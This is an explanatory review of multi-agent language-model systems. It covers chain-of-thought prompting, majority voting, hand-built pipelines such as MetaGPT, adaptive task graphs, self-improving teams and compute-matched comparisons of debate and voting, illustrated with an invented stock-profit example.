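# Multi-agent LLM systems: fixed prompts, hand-built pipelines and teams that improve themselves

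## What an agent team is made of and what it means for it to improve

A multi-agent system built from language models, or agent team for short, is a set of programs that divide a task and pass results to one another until one produces the answer. Each program pairs a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, with instructions for one part of the job. People use agent teams to write software, search the web and analyse medical or financial data. A person has usually written the instructions and decided what each program passes on and to which other program. Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* that these choices mostly stay fixed once the team is in use. A self-improving team's own experience leads to lasting changes that raise its score on new tasks.

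### From a language model to an agent

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, estimating how probable each possible next token is and picking a probable one. Apart from chance, what it writes depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one use to the next. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing, such as instructions, a question or some examples. Anyone can edit a prompt in a minute, but changing the weights requires access to them and more training.

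Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example with only the answer, the model wrongly answered 27. When the example spelled out its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this kind of prompt more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. The content of the steps seems to matter, since replacing them with a row of dots did no better than having no steps. At first, each new kind of task needed its own hand-written examples. Also in 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step"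 helped on many benchmarks without any examples, though often by less, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Many models now reason in writing without being asked, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that explicitly asking for reasoning may hinder models specially trained to do it. Unprompted reasoning also makes the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting hard to measure. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Ariel, Hadad and colleagues told 29 models to show no working under any circumstances, but the models still wrote long answers to a third of the grade-school maths questions. On competition maths, chain-of-thought prompting improved the most accurate model's score by 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for only the result. The gain was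 16.0 points when the researchers instead wrote the opening of the direct answer themselves and cut the model off a few words later. A claim that a team beats "a single direct answer" therefore means little unless we know how the researchers obtained that answer.

Self-consistency samples several independently reasoned answers from the same model and takes the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, got 56.5% on GSM8K with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any other, so a model that is right in only 30% of samples will still get the right answer by vote if its wrong answers scatter widely. If there are just two plausible answers, a majority of five independent samples is wrong about 16% of the time when each sample is wrong 30% of the time, but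 about 84% of the time when each is wrong 70% of the time. In the second case, more samples make the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this second pattern for small models on most of the hard science problems in its test.

A related problem is that strong models repeat the mistakes they still make. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a test of models on the US law school admission exam, the leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89 to 95% of 1,037 practice questions. They usually did so even on the questions they got wrong. Voting corrected OpenAI's GPT-5 on only 18 of the 1,037 questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) attributes this to reasoning itself, which makes errors rarer but more alike.

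A tool is software that a model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the software runs it, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. An agent is a language model with a role, a prompt and possibly tools that does part of a task. Many agents also have a memory. Fang and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task and disappears when the task ends, from long-term memory, which persists across tasks. An agent team is several agents that pass results or messages to one another while working on one task. Its pipeline is the arrangement of agents and steps, including who acts, in what order, and who receives which output. Many papers call this a "workflow" or "topology" instead. Teams made up of a planner and specialists are common, and a well-known example is MetaGPT, which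 imitates the procedures of a software company.

### Three agents and a wrong date

A small invented task shows the parts working together. Three investors bought shares in the same company, each at the closing price on the day the purchase went through. Which of them first had a profit of at least $600, and when? The broker's records look like this:

| Investor | Shares | Order date | Purchase date |
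|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 2 March | 2 March |
| Ben | 60 | 2 March | 9 March |
| Chloe | 80 | 16 March | 16 March |

An investor's profit on a given day is the number of shares times the difference between that day's price and the purchase price. The first five columns below give the dates, the prices and the true profits. The last column gives the profit Ben would have had if he had bought on 2 March.

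| Date | Price | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ben, wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | $20 | $0 | – | – | $0 |
| 9 March | $26 | $300 | $0 | – | $360 |
| 16 March | $30 | $500 | $240 | $0 | $600 |
| 23 March | $32 | $600 | $360 | $160 | $720 |
| 30 March | $36 | $800 | $600 | $480 | $960 |
| 6 April | $41 | $1,050 | $900 | $880 | $1,260 |

The right answer is Ana, on 23 March, when her 50 shares have each gained $12.

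The team has a planner, an extractor and a calculator. In one run, the planner writes a sensible plan to find how many shares each investor holds and what they paid, work out the profit on each date, and name the first investor to reach $600. The extractor reads the records and reports that Ana has 50 shares bought at $20, Ben has 60 at $20 and Chloe has 80 at $30. For Ben, it mistakenly reads the order date, 2 March, instead of the purchase date, 9 March. The calculator then computes Ben's profit on 16 March as 60 × ($30 − $20) = $600, compares it with Ana's $500 on the same day, and the team answers "Ben, on 16 March".

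All of the calculator's sums are correct, but someone who saw only the final answer might well blame the calculator because it produced the wrong name. Finding the extractor's mistake, which researchers call failure attribution, requires seeing the intermediate outputs.

### The notation, and what "better" means

The symbols come mostly from Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents*, who treat a pipeline as a sequence of nodes. Node n receives an input I_n, usually the output of the node before it and sometimes material from outside, and uses its prompt P_n and its tools T_n to produce an output O_n. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give each node its own model as well. Call it M_n, and one step of a run is

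O_n = M_n(I_n, P_n, T_n).

The team A consists of all the nodes (P_n, T_n, M_n) plus E, the connections that carry outputs from one node to another. In the investor team, node 1 is the planner, node 2 the extractor and node 3 the calculator. T_1 is empty, T_2 contains a function that opens the broker's records and the price table, and T_3 contains a function for arithmetic. The run record, τ, stores every agent's input, output, prompt and tool calls in one attempt. In the failed run, the error is in O_2 and reaches the calculator as part of I_3.

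Papers divide the parts of an agent team differently. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) splits each node's settings into numerical ones, such as weights, and textual ones, such as prompts. The distinction matters because training algorithms can compute how a small change in a weight would affect a numerical score, but no one can do the same calculation for a change in a sentence. The survey also notes that the route through a team may depend on the question, so a task may not use every connection even when the connections are fixed.

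To compare two versions of a team one needs a score. Let μ be a function that compares the team's answer with the correct one and returns a number from 0 to 1; for the investor task it could return 1 if both the name and the date are right and 0 otherwise. The quantity to raise is the expected score over the kind of task the team will meet:

J(A) = E[μ(A(x), y)],

where x is a task drawn at random, y its correct answer and E[…] the average over such draws (not to be confused with the connections E). Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, uses this objective with the weights and the pipeline held constant, so that only the prompts P_1, P_2 and so on can vary, and adds a limit on how many trial runs the search may use. Without some limit on cost the comparison of methods gets muddled, since a method that tries more versions will tend to find a better one.

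Nobody can compute J(A) exactly, because the future tasks are unknown. Developers estimate it on tasks with known answers, which they divide into a development set for choosing between versions of the team and a test set for measuring the chosen version. They need the separate test set because the best development score may be partly luck. For example, suppose twenty versions would all score 60% in the long run, and each is tried on 50 development tasks. The typical chance error of each score is about 7 points, so if the errors are independent, the luckiest version will score around 73%. On fresh tasks, its expected score is still 60%. Chen accordingly selects prompts for multi-step systems by development score alone. When repeating an older method's experiments, however, Chen keeps that method's protocol and reports the best test score among five finalists, which Chen acknowledges is optimistic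 in absolute terms.

An improvement is also a difference between two versions, so a high score alone is not evidence of one. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that takes a system from 80% to 70% and another that takes a system from 30% to 60%. The first edit is harmful, but it would rank higher if edits were judged by the score after the edit.

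### Trying again and changing for good

After the failed run, someone could add "check Ben's date" to the conversation and have the team try again. It would probably then answer Ana. The next day, with different investors and records, the team would start from the same P_2 and could make the same mistake, because the correction disappeared with the conversation.

The literature has several names for this distinction. Chen, Xu and colleagues distinguish changes within an episode from changes between episodes, where an episode can include several attempts at the same problem. Gao and colleagues call the two "intra-test-time" and "inter-test-time" evolution, as does *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it has a persistent effect on behaviour, but their survey includes many methods that work only within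 a task.

A change to the team counts as improvement only if the next task starts from the changed team, however large the change is. *Inherit-MAS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) designs a team for a task, runs it, has a separate model judge the outcome, and then removes agents or edits prompts and connections before running it again. This reorganises A thoroughly, but the store of earlier results belongs to the one task, and the next task begins with a newly designed team. Even a change of weights can be temporary. Gao and colleagues describe a method that briefly trains a model on a question it is uncertain about, uses it to answer, and then resets the weights.

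Retries can still help on the task in hand, which is all there is to gain if the task will never recur. But they add a cost to every task, while the cost of finding a rule is incurred once. Suppose a run costs $0.10 and a second attempt on every task would fix most misread dates, while finding a rule that prevents the same errors costs $20 in trial runs. The rule pays for itself after 200 tasks. For only fifty tasks, retries are cheaper.

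A lasting change can be a bad one. Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had models repeatedly rewrite expert-written instruction documents without trying them on a task or judging the result. After thirty rounds, agents that used the documents did 15 points worse on average on the SkillsBench benchmark. The rewriting had pulled the text towards what the models would have written anyway, and the expert knowledge they would not have included was lost first. Nothing in the procedure connected these lasting changes to J(A).

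### What there is to change

"An agent can get better at its job without a new model," as Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, puts it. For the investor team, the options run from one added sentence to a different way of looking for changes:

| What changes | Where it sits | What it could mean for the investor team |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | P_2 | Add a sentence to the extractor's prompt: use the purchase date to find the price paid |
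| Tools | T_2 | Give the extractor a function that returns the purchase price for a named investor |
| Stored lessons | Long-term memory, which adds text to P_2 when relevant | Keep a note that broker records carry two dates, and retrieve it for similar tasks |
| Pipeline | The set of nodes and E | Add an agent that compares the extracted figures with the records before the calculator starts |
| Model weights | M_2 | Train the extractor's model on runs in which it read such records correctly |
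| Improvement procedure | Outside A | Make the search for changes check extracted data against its source before it suggests any edit |

Several of these changes would fix the failed run, but one failure gives little indication of which fix will work on other tasks. The sentence "Ben bought on 9 March" would fix this task and no other. "Always use the later date" would also fix it, but would give wrong answers on records that list a sale after the purchase. Even the sensible rule about purchase dates is harmful if the team applies it to a question about who placed an order first. A checking agent would address a wider range of errors than any of these sentences, but it uses extra compute on every run, even when the extractor was right.

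The last row needs a little more explanation. Some model or program has to propose the changes, and it is useful to keep this optimiser apart from the agents that do the task, even when the same language model plays both parts. Gao and colleagues write the optimiser's work as a function f that takes the current team, the record of a run and the feedback on it, and returns a new team:

A_new = f(A, τ, r),

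with r for the feedback, which may be a number or a written assessment. Everything in the table except the last row changes A and leaves f alone. Changing f means getting better at finding improvements. Zhao (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, gives an example: before the system tests a proposed change, a separate component predicts which tasks the change will help or hurt, and the system later revises that component in the light of what happened. The approach beat an earlier system without such predictions in all four areas tested, among them coding and the grading of olympiad mathematics, and some gain remained when both had the same token budget.

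A team that goes through a hundred rounds of prompt edits with the same f may become much better at its tasks without becoming any better at improving itself. Wen (2026) stresses this distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, and finds that systems have improved how they produce their own updates only in limited settings, and that no one has yet shown that this improvement reliably accelerates.

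## Building a team by hand, and where it stops adapting

Developers improve most agent teams by hand. They write the prompts, run the team on a few tasks, read the output, edit something and try again. They have roughly five decisions to make: how to split the task, what to put in each role prompt, what format the messages take, which agent acts when, and what to check.

### Five decisions for the investor team

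A good place to split a task is where a person or a program can check one agent's output without redoing the rest, such as the list of purchases that the extractor passes to the calculator. Splitting also limits what each agent has to read. The calculator never sees the broker's records, so its input stays short, but it cannot detect a misread date.

Many role prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports a test of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made the results worse. Telling the extractor "You are a world-class financial analyst" therefore probably helps less than telling it plainly what to read, what to return and what to do when a record is unclear.

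The extractor could return its findings in ordinary sentences, or it could fill in four fields for each investor: name, number of shares, purchase date and price paid. Fields let ordinary software read the message and reject it if a date is missing, but the model may fail to follow the format. *MASLab* (2025), which brings many agent teams into one codebase, includes an error analysis of AgentVerse, a hand-built team that starts by having a model recruit a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With the fairly small model Qwen-2.5-14B, broken formats caused more than half of the team's failures on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro, and about a fifth on a set of hard science questions. The researchers chose AgentVerse because it was an outlier, but they saw similar problems in other teams.

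The developer can fix the order of the agents in code, so that the extractor always runs before the calculator, or let a model choose which agent acts next. A fixed order guarantees that the calculator has an input, but not that the input is good. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a fixed-sequence team that committed to a confident probability even though the later agents had never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

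Checks written in advance mostly catch the failures that someone foresaw, which makes them harder to design than they look. Suppose a program checks that the price in each of the extractor's entries matches the closing price on the entry's date. Ben's entry lists 60 shares at $20 on 2 March. The shares did close at $20 that day, so the entry passes even though the date is wrong. To catch the mistake, the program has to reopen the broker's records and compare the date with the purchase-date column. But a developer who thinks of that check already knows that the records contain two dates, and could have mentioned it in the extractor's prompt.

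### MetaGPT's software company

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) made all five decisions for a team that turns a short request, such as "Create a snake game", into a working program. They copied a software company's division of labour and its standard operating procedures, which are the written rules for who produces which document and what it must contain.

The team has five roles. A Product Manager, which can search the web, turns the request into a requirements document with user stories and an analysis of competing products. An Architect turns that document into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, plus a diagram of how the parts call one another. A Project Manager divides the files into tasks, an Engineer writes the code, and a QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes tests for it. Each role's prompt gives a name, a profile, a goal and constraints.

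MetaGPT's agents exchange documents in set formats instead of chatting. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the telephone game, in which a message changes a little each time someone repeats it. ChatDev, another simulated software company from 2023, instead has its agents settle the design and the code through a chain of conversations. In MetaGPT, agents post their documents to a shared message pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs. The Architect, for example, mainly follows the requirements and can ignore the test reports. An agent starts only when everything it depends on has arrived, so the subscriptions largely determine the order of work.

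In the first versions, agents checked code by reading it, and they overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues then had the Engineer write small tests, run them with the code, and fix whatever failed, with at most three retries. In a worked example in their appendix, the QA Engineer's test file looks thorough, but the line that should load the class under test is only a comment. A reader could easily miss this, but running the file as printed would produce an error before any test ran.

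### How much the design contributed

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with automated tests. MetaGPT, running on GPT-4, solved 85.9% of them, and 87.7% of the 427 problems in a similar benchmark called MBPP. Both figures were records at the time. MetaGPT submitted one program per problem, but its agents could run and repair the program first, which raised the scores by 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

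The team's lead over a single GPT-4 call on HumanEval is much less impressive against a stronger baseline, falling from 19 points to 5. Hong and colleagues use a baseline of 67%, taken from OpenAI's report on the model. In an appendix, they ran GPT-4 themselves, five times in each of three set-ups. Sending it the bare problem gave an average of 72.4%. Using a little software to extract the program from the model's reply raised the average to 81.2%, and a prompt that asked only for code gave 80.0%.

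Without the 4.2 points from running the code, the team would have scored 81.7%. That is half a point above GPT-4 with proper extraction, or about the value of one HumanEval problem (0.6 points). So if the team used a comparable version of GPT-4, running the code accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the roles and documents added almost nothing on these short problems. The scores are also no longer remarkable. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters solved 74.4% of HumanEval without writing out its reasoning.

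Short functions may be the wrong test for a simulated company, since they give an architect agent little to design. Hong and colleagues also put together 70 larger tasks, including games and a program for managing customer records. People graded the resulting programs from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections, compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's.

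This evidence is thin, because the main comparison used only seven of the 70 tasks. The appendix compares the same seven task by task and gives averages of 3.9 and 2.1. The seven may also have been easier than the rest, since MetaGPT without the code-running step averaged 3.67 in the main comparison but 3.36 over all 70 tasks. Hong and colleagues measure efficiency in tokens per line of code. MetaGPT used half as many as ChatDev by this measure, but it used 62% more tokens in total and wrote more than three times as many lines. A team that did the same job with a shorter program would look less efficient.

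To find out whether the roles mattered, Hong and colleagues removed some of them and averaged the results over two tasks:

| Roles in the team | Grade (1 to 4) | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
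| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did far better than the Engineer alone and cost about 50% more. The roles also seem to depend on one another. Adding a Project Manager to the first two roles didn't change the grade, but adding one to a team that already had an Architect raised it from 2.5 to 4.0, perhaps because a Project Manager can divide up the work once there is a list of files. However, with only two tasks, one lucky program could produce a difference of that size. The Engineer alone may also have done worse because its prompt was written for an agent that receives a design. A fairer test would have given it a prompt for the whole job and the same $1.39 to spend.

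### An instruction that stays the same

A common objection to designs like MetaGPT's is that they do not adapt. MetaGPT starts each project as if it were the first, apart from an experimental mechanism that revises the role constraints between projects. Chain-of-thought prompting is a simpler design with the same limitation, since the whole design can be one sentence that stays the same after a failure.

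How much the instruction helps depends on the task. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracing an algorithm, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

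Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Written reasoning helped mainly with carrying it out, but models did even better when they wrote only the plan and passed it to a program that solves equations or logic problems. In the investor team, the calculator already has a function for arithmetic, so step-by-step reasoning helps it less. The extractor's job is reading, where step-by-step reasoning helps only a little on average.

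*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* confirms the split between kinds of task with newer data. Across three models, written reasoning added about 60 points on two maths benchmarks but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on a set of science questions. On HumanEval, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 28.7 points but raised another model's by 23.2. A developer who tuned the prompt on one of these two models and then switched to the other could therefore find that written reasoning now lowered the score.

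Telling a model to "think step by step" also helps less if it already reasons without the instruction. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each. The instruction raised the average accuracy of some ordinary models, by as much as 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among the models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, and their answers took 20 to 80% longer.

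The instruction also made some ordinary models in this study less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points. Later agents in a pipeline build on the output of a single run, so an agent that occasionally fails an easy step can do more damage than its average accuracy suggests.

Worked examples, which made the method famous, have also lost some of their value. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues) found that adding them did not improve mathematical reasoning over the plain instruction for recent strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series. For the newest models, it is hard even to define a comparison between reasoning and answering directly. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly, and flagship models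 no longer let users switch reasoning off.

This does not mean that the instruction is usually harmful. But a sentence that improved results in 2022 may now only slow the team down, and nothing in a fixed team signals the change. Finding out whether to delete it requires new tests for every agent and every model.

### How teams fail

Evidence about whole pipelines comes from records of what went wrong in them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) observed that agent teams often gain very little on popular benchmarks. They read 150 run records closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into three groups. The first group covers the design of the system, including agents that disobey the task specification. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. The third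 covers missing or inadequate checks on the result. They then validated a language model as an annotator and used it to apply the list at a larger scale. Their dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled run records from seven team frameworks.

The failed investor run would fit at least two of these groups, because the extractor could have asked which date to use and no one checked its output. A label therefore helps a developer start a repair, but the developer still has to choose between a new prompt and a new check. In two case studies, Cemri and colleagues used their list to guide changes to existing teams and concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions.

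The list is only partial evidence that fixed designs are the problem. Agents can ignore one another in a flexible team too, and a count of failures doesn't show how many a different design would have prevented. But many of the failures involve things a person wrote, such as specifications, communication rules and checks. When one of these is faulty, a fixed team runs into the same fault on every task until someone edits it.

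The list also reflects the teams it came from, which shared a workspace and an orchestrator (a component that directs the agents). *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep private information and act for different people. Some of their failures have no equivalent on the earlier list. For example, one agent may have a useful capability that the others never discover.

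### When the model or the subject changes

A hand-built team can also get worse when its topic or underlying model changes, even if its prompts stay the same. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) work on a commercial team that reads hundreds of documents and writes a report with citations. They describe prompts as brittle because instructions full of chemical engineering terms may not suit biomedical questions, and moving to another model can change the quality of the results considerably. Each such change leads to another long round of manual trial and error.

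They state this from experience and did not measure it, but they did measure how much careful prompt writing can improve results. With prompts that experts had refined for more than a year, the team scored 0.667 out of 1 on 50 computer science questions, as judged by a language model. With one-line prompts, it scored 0.513. An automatic method that started from the one-line prompts reached 0.705, but its lead over the experts is uncertain because there were so few questions and no significance tests.

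Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with different models. On five of their software tasks, it averaged 3.8 out of 4 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, which also took twice as long as GPT-4. Part of the drop must come from the models being weaker, and the experiment cannot separate that from a poor fit between model and prompts. The AgentVerse failures are better evidence of poor fit. A model that cannot reliably fill in a recruitment form might still be able to solve the maths problem, but the pipeline fails before the model can try.

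### Plans that change during the task

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, compared fixed plans with plans that the agents themselves can revise. Their framework, LATTE, gives one lead agent and four workers a shared graph. Its nodes are subtasks, and an arrow from u to v means that v cannot start until u is done. The lead draws a first version from the task description. After that, a worker that comes across unexpected work can add a node, and an idle worker can claim any node that is ready. If V_t is the set of subtasks at round t, the ready ones form what Mieczkowski and colleagues call the frontier:

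F_t = {v in V_t : v is pending, and u is done for every arrow u → v}.

With w workers, the software activates the smaller of |F_t| and w, so every active worker has a subtask. Only the lead can take a stalled subtask away from a worker or ask a second agent to verify a finished one. In the investor task, an extractor that noticed the two date columns could add a subtask to find out which date determines the price, and the calculation would wait for the answer.

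The experiment gave three tasks to five kinds of team, each with five agents. One task was to find patterns in employee data with uninformative column names. Another was to fix eight bugs that the researchers had planted in a signal-processing library. The last was to extend a text-processing library, and here the task description listed every required function in advance. Each team tried each task ten times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten times with GPT-5.2. The "frozen plan" below is a version of LATTE in which no one could change the graph once work had begun:

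| | LATTE | Frozen plan | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis, accuracy | 96% | 88% | 75% |
| Debugging, accuracy | 100% | 44% | 32% |
| Library extension, accuracy | 40% | 40% | 6% |
| Tokens per successful trial, average | 148,000 | 297,000 | 397,000 |
| Minutes per successful trial, average | 3.5 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

The frozen plan tied with LATTE on accuracy in the one task where the agents knew all the parts beforehand, though it still used more tokens. It fell furthest behind LATTE in debugging, where a team learns what is broken by running the tests, and one repair can expose another fault. This is fairly good evidence that fixed plans work better when the structure of a task is known in advance than when it emerges during the work.

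The size of the gap is less trustworthy, because freezing the graph also switched off the reassignment of stalled work, the verification steps and the automatic creation of repair tasks after a failed test. The workers were still prompted to add a follow-up task if tests were still failing, although the software no longer allowed it. Some of the 56-point difference in debugging may come from those losses rather than from the frozen plan itself.

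MetaGPT's scores are an even poorer guide to what a fixed pipeline can achieve. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the original 2023 code to reproduce the published procedure faithfully. In that procedure, the Architect decides where files go, so the finished work could end up in the wrong place for the task. Anyone building a pipeline by hand for these three tasks would have specified where to save the files.

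Compared with a team that had no fixed structure, LATTE's graph mainly reduced waste. Five equal agents that coordinated only by broadcasting messages averaged 74% accuracy, against 80% for LATTE (not a statistically significant difference) and 58% for the frozen plan. But they used nearly three times as many tokens as LATTE and overwrote one another's work 35 times per trial, compared with 4 times under LATTE.

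Like a retry, though, LATTE's adaptation ends with the task: the next run begins with the same prompts and an empty graph.

### What fixed pipelines do well

When code enforces the order of steps, agents cannot skip or reorder them. In MetaGPT, for example, the Engineer never starts before a design exists. LATTE also enforces some rules in code. Its software rejects any change to the graph that would make two subtasks wait for each other, and when several workers claim the same subtask, it gives the subtask to only one of them.

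Fixed pipelines are also easy to inspect because each role produces a known document at a known point. A developer can read the documents in order and look for the first one that contains the error. For the investor team, that means opening the extractor's output and comparing three lines with the broker's records. The developer can then change one prompt and rerun the same sequence. The result would be harder to interpret if the sequence changed from run to run. MetaGPT is not ideal for this, since Hong and colleagues list interrupting an agent or restarting from a chosen point as an unsolved difficulty for users.

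Cost is easier to predict when steps and retries are limited. Without the code-running step, MetaGPT cost an average of $1.12 per project across the 70 software tasks, and the projects that Hong and colleagues list individually cost between $0.90 and $1.51. Even with these limits, the cost can still be high and can vary with the kind of work. In the comparison with LATTE, MetaGPT averaged 236,000 tokens on debugging and 707,000 on the library extension.

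Experts have also built at least one team by hand that beat the automatic designs tested against it. An investor team that receives the same kind of records from the same broker every day may need only a fixed order and a check against the purchase-date column. If the broker renames that column, the developer will have to update the team.

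## Checking whether the task needs a team at all

One agent with both of the investor team's tools could read the three records and do the sums itself. With the budget of all three agents, it could do this several times and take a vote on the answer. A compute-matched comparison gives both systems the same budget of tokens, money or samples, so that a team can't win just by using more.

### What a debate costs

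In a debate, K agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, for T rounds in all. That takes about KT model calls, but the number of calls understates the cost, because from the second round on each agent also reads what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent samples the same tokens would buy. If a prompt has c tokens and an answer has ℓ, one sample costs c + ℓ. In each of the T − 1 later rounds, K agents each read K − 1 messages of ℓ tokens, so the whole debate costs

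KT(c + ℓ) + (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ.

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples, k:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate makes ten calls and its agents read 20 messages, each half as long as a sample. So k = 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, and a fair comparison is with a vote over 20 answers. A third round raises k to 35, or to 52.5 if the agents reread all the messages from every earlier round. The formula counts tokens read and written equally. Providers usually charge less for reading, so a comparison at equal cost would allow fewer samples.

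The team and the single-agent system often don't need to cost exactly the same for a comparison to be useful. A developer can show that the team helps if it beats a single-agent system that costs at least as much, and that it doesn't help if a cheaper single-agent system does as well.

### Voting and talking

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested debates among five agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages their results over 14 pairs of a model and a benchmark:

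| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 0.670 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 0.747 |
| Two-round debate among five agents | 0.715 |

The five answers in the vote come from the debate's first round, before any agent had read another's answer. Voting on them would have gained almost 8 points over a single answer. The discussion that followed lost about 3 of those points and added to the cost, so the full debate gained 4.5.

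Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule after hearing the others. An agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale in this model, meaning that its expected value after the next round is its current value. An agent that assigns the right answer a probability of 60% may move to 80% or 40%, but the average stays at 60%. Real agents need not behave this way, and Choi and colleagues also analyse cases in which the average changes.

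A simpler model in *PACE* gives a condition for when it moves up. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during it, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The expected change in p is

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the turning point is 75%. Agents that are right 60% of the time gain 6 points from a round, while agents that are right 90% of the time lose 6. The model assumes that a and b don't depend on how many of the others are right. That is unrealistic, but it does suggest why discussion might help weak agents and harm strong ones.

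Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies covering 516 team configurations. On average, the teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single greedy answer, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. They scored 4.2 points below single-agent baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. Five of the studies compared the same teams with both a greedy answer and a sampled baseline. The team beat the greedy answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the greedy answer were small enough to be noise.

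We can't infer from these averages how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Where the original researchers had matched a resource such as thinking tokens, the average gap was only 1.2 points, and that figure comes from two studies.

### What agents can tell one another

Discussion has more to offer if the agents know different things. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared the evidence that every agent has, and X_1 to X_K the private evidence of each agent. Write I for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if

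I(Y; X_1, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0,

then the transcript H of any discussion satisfies

I(Y; H | X_shared) = 0.

If the agents' private evidence adds nothing to the evidence they share, their conversation adds nothing either. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. If three copies of the extractor all have the broker's records, their messages cannot add any fact about Ben's purchase that is missing from the records.

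The theorem assumes an ideal reader who gets everything out of the evidence, which language models don't do. The extractor's record contained the right date, but it still returned the wrong one. A second agent could correct the error by rereading the same record, but a longer chain of reasoning or another sample can also provide that extra computation. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether debate or voting gives better results for the same amount of computation. It also doesn't cover outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, because that adds new information.

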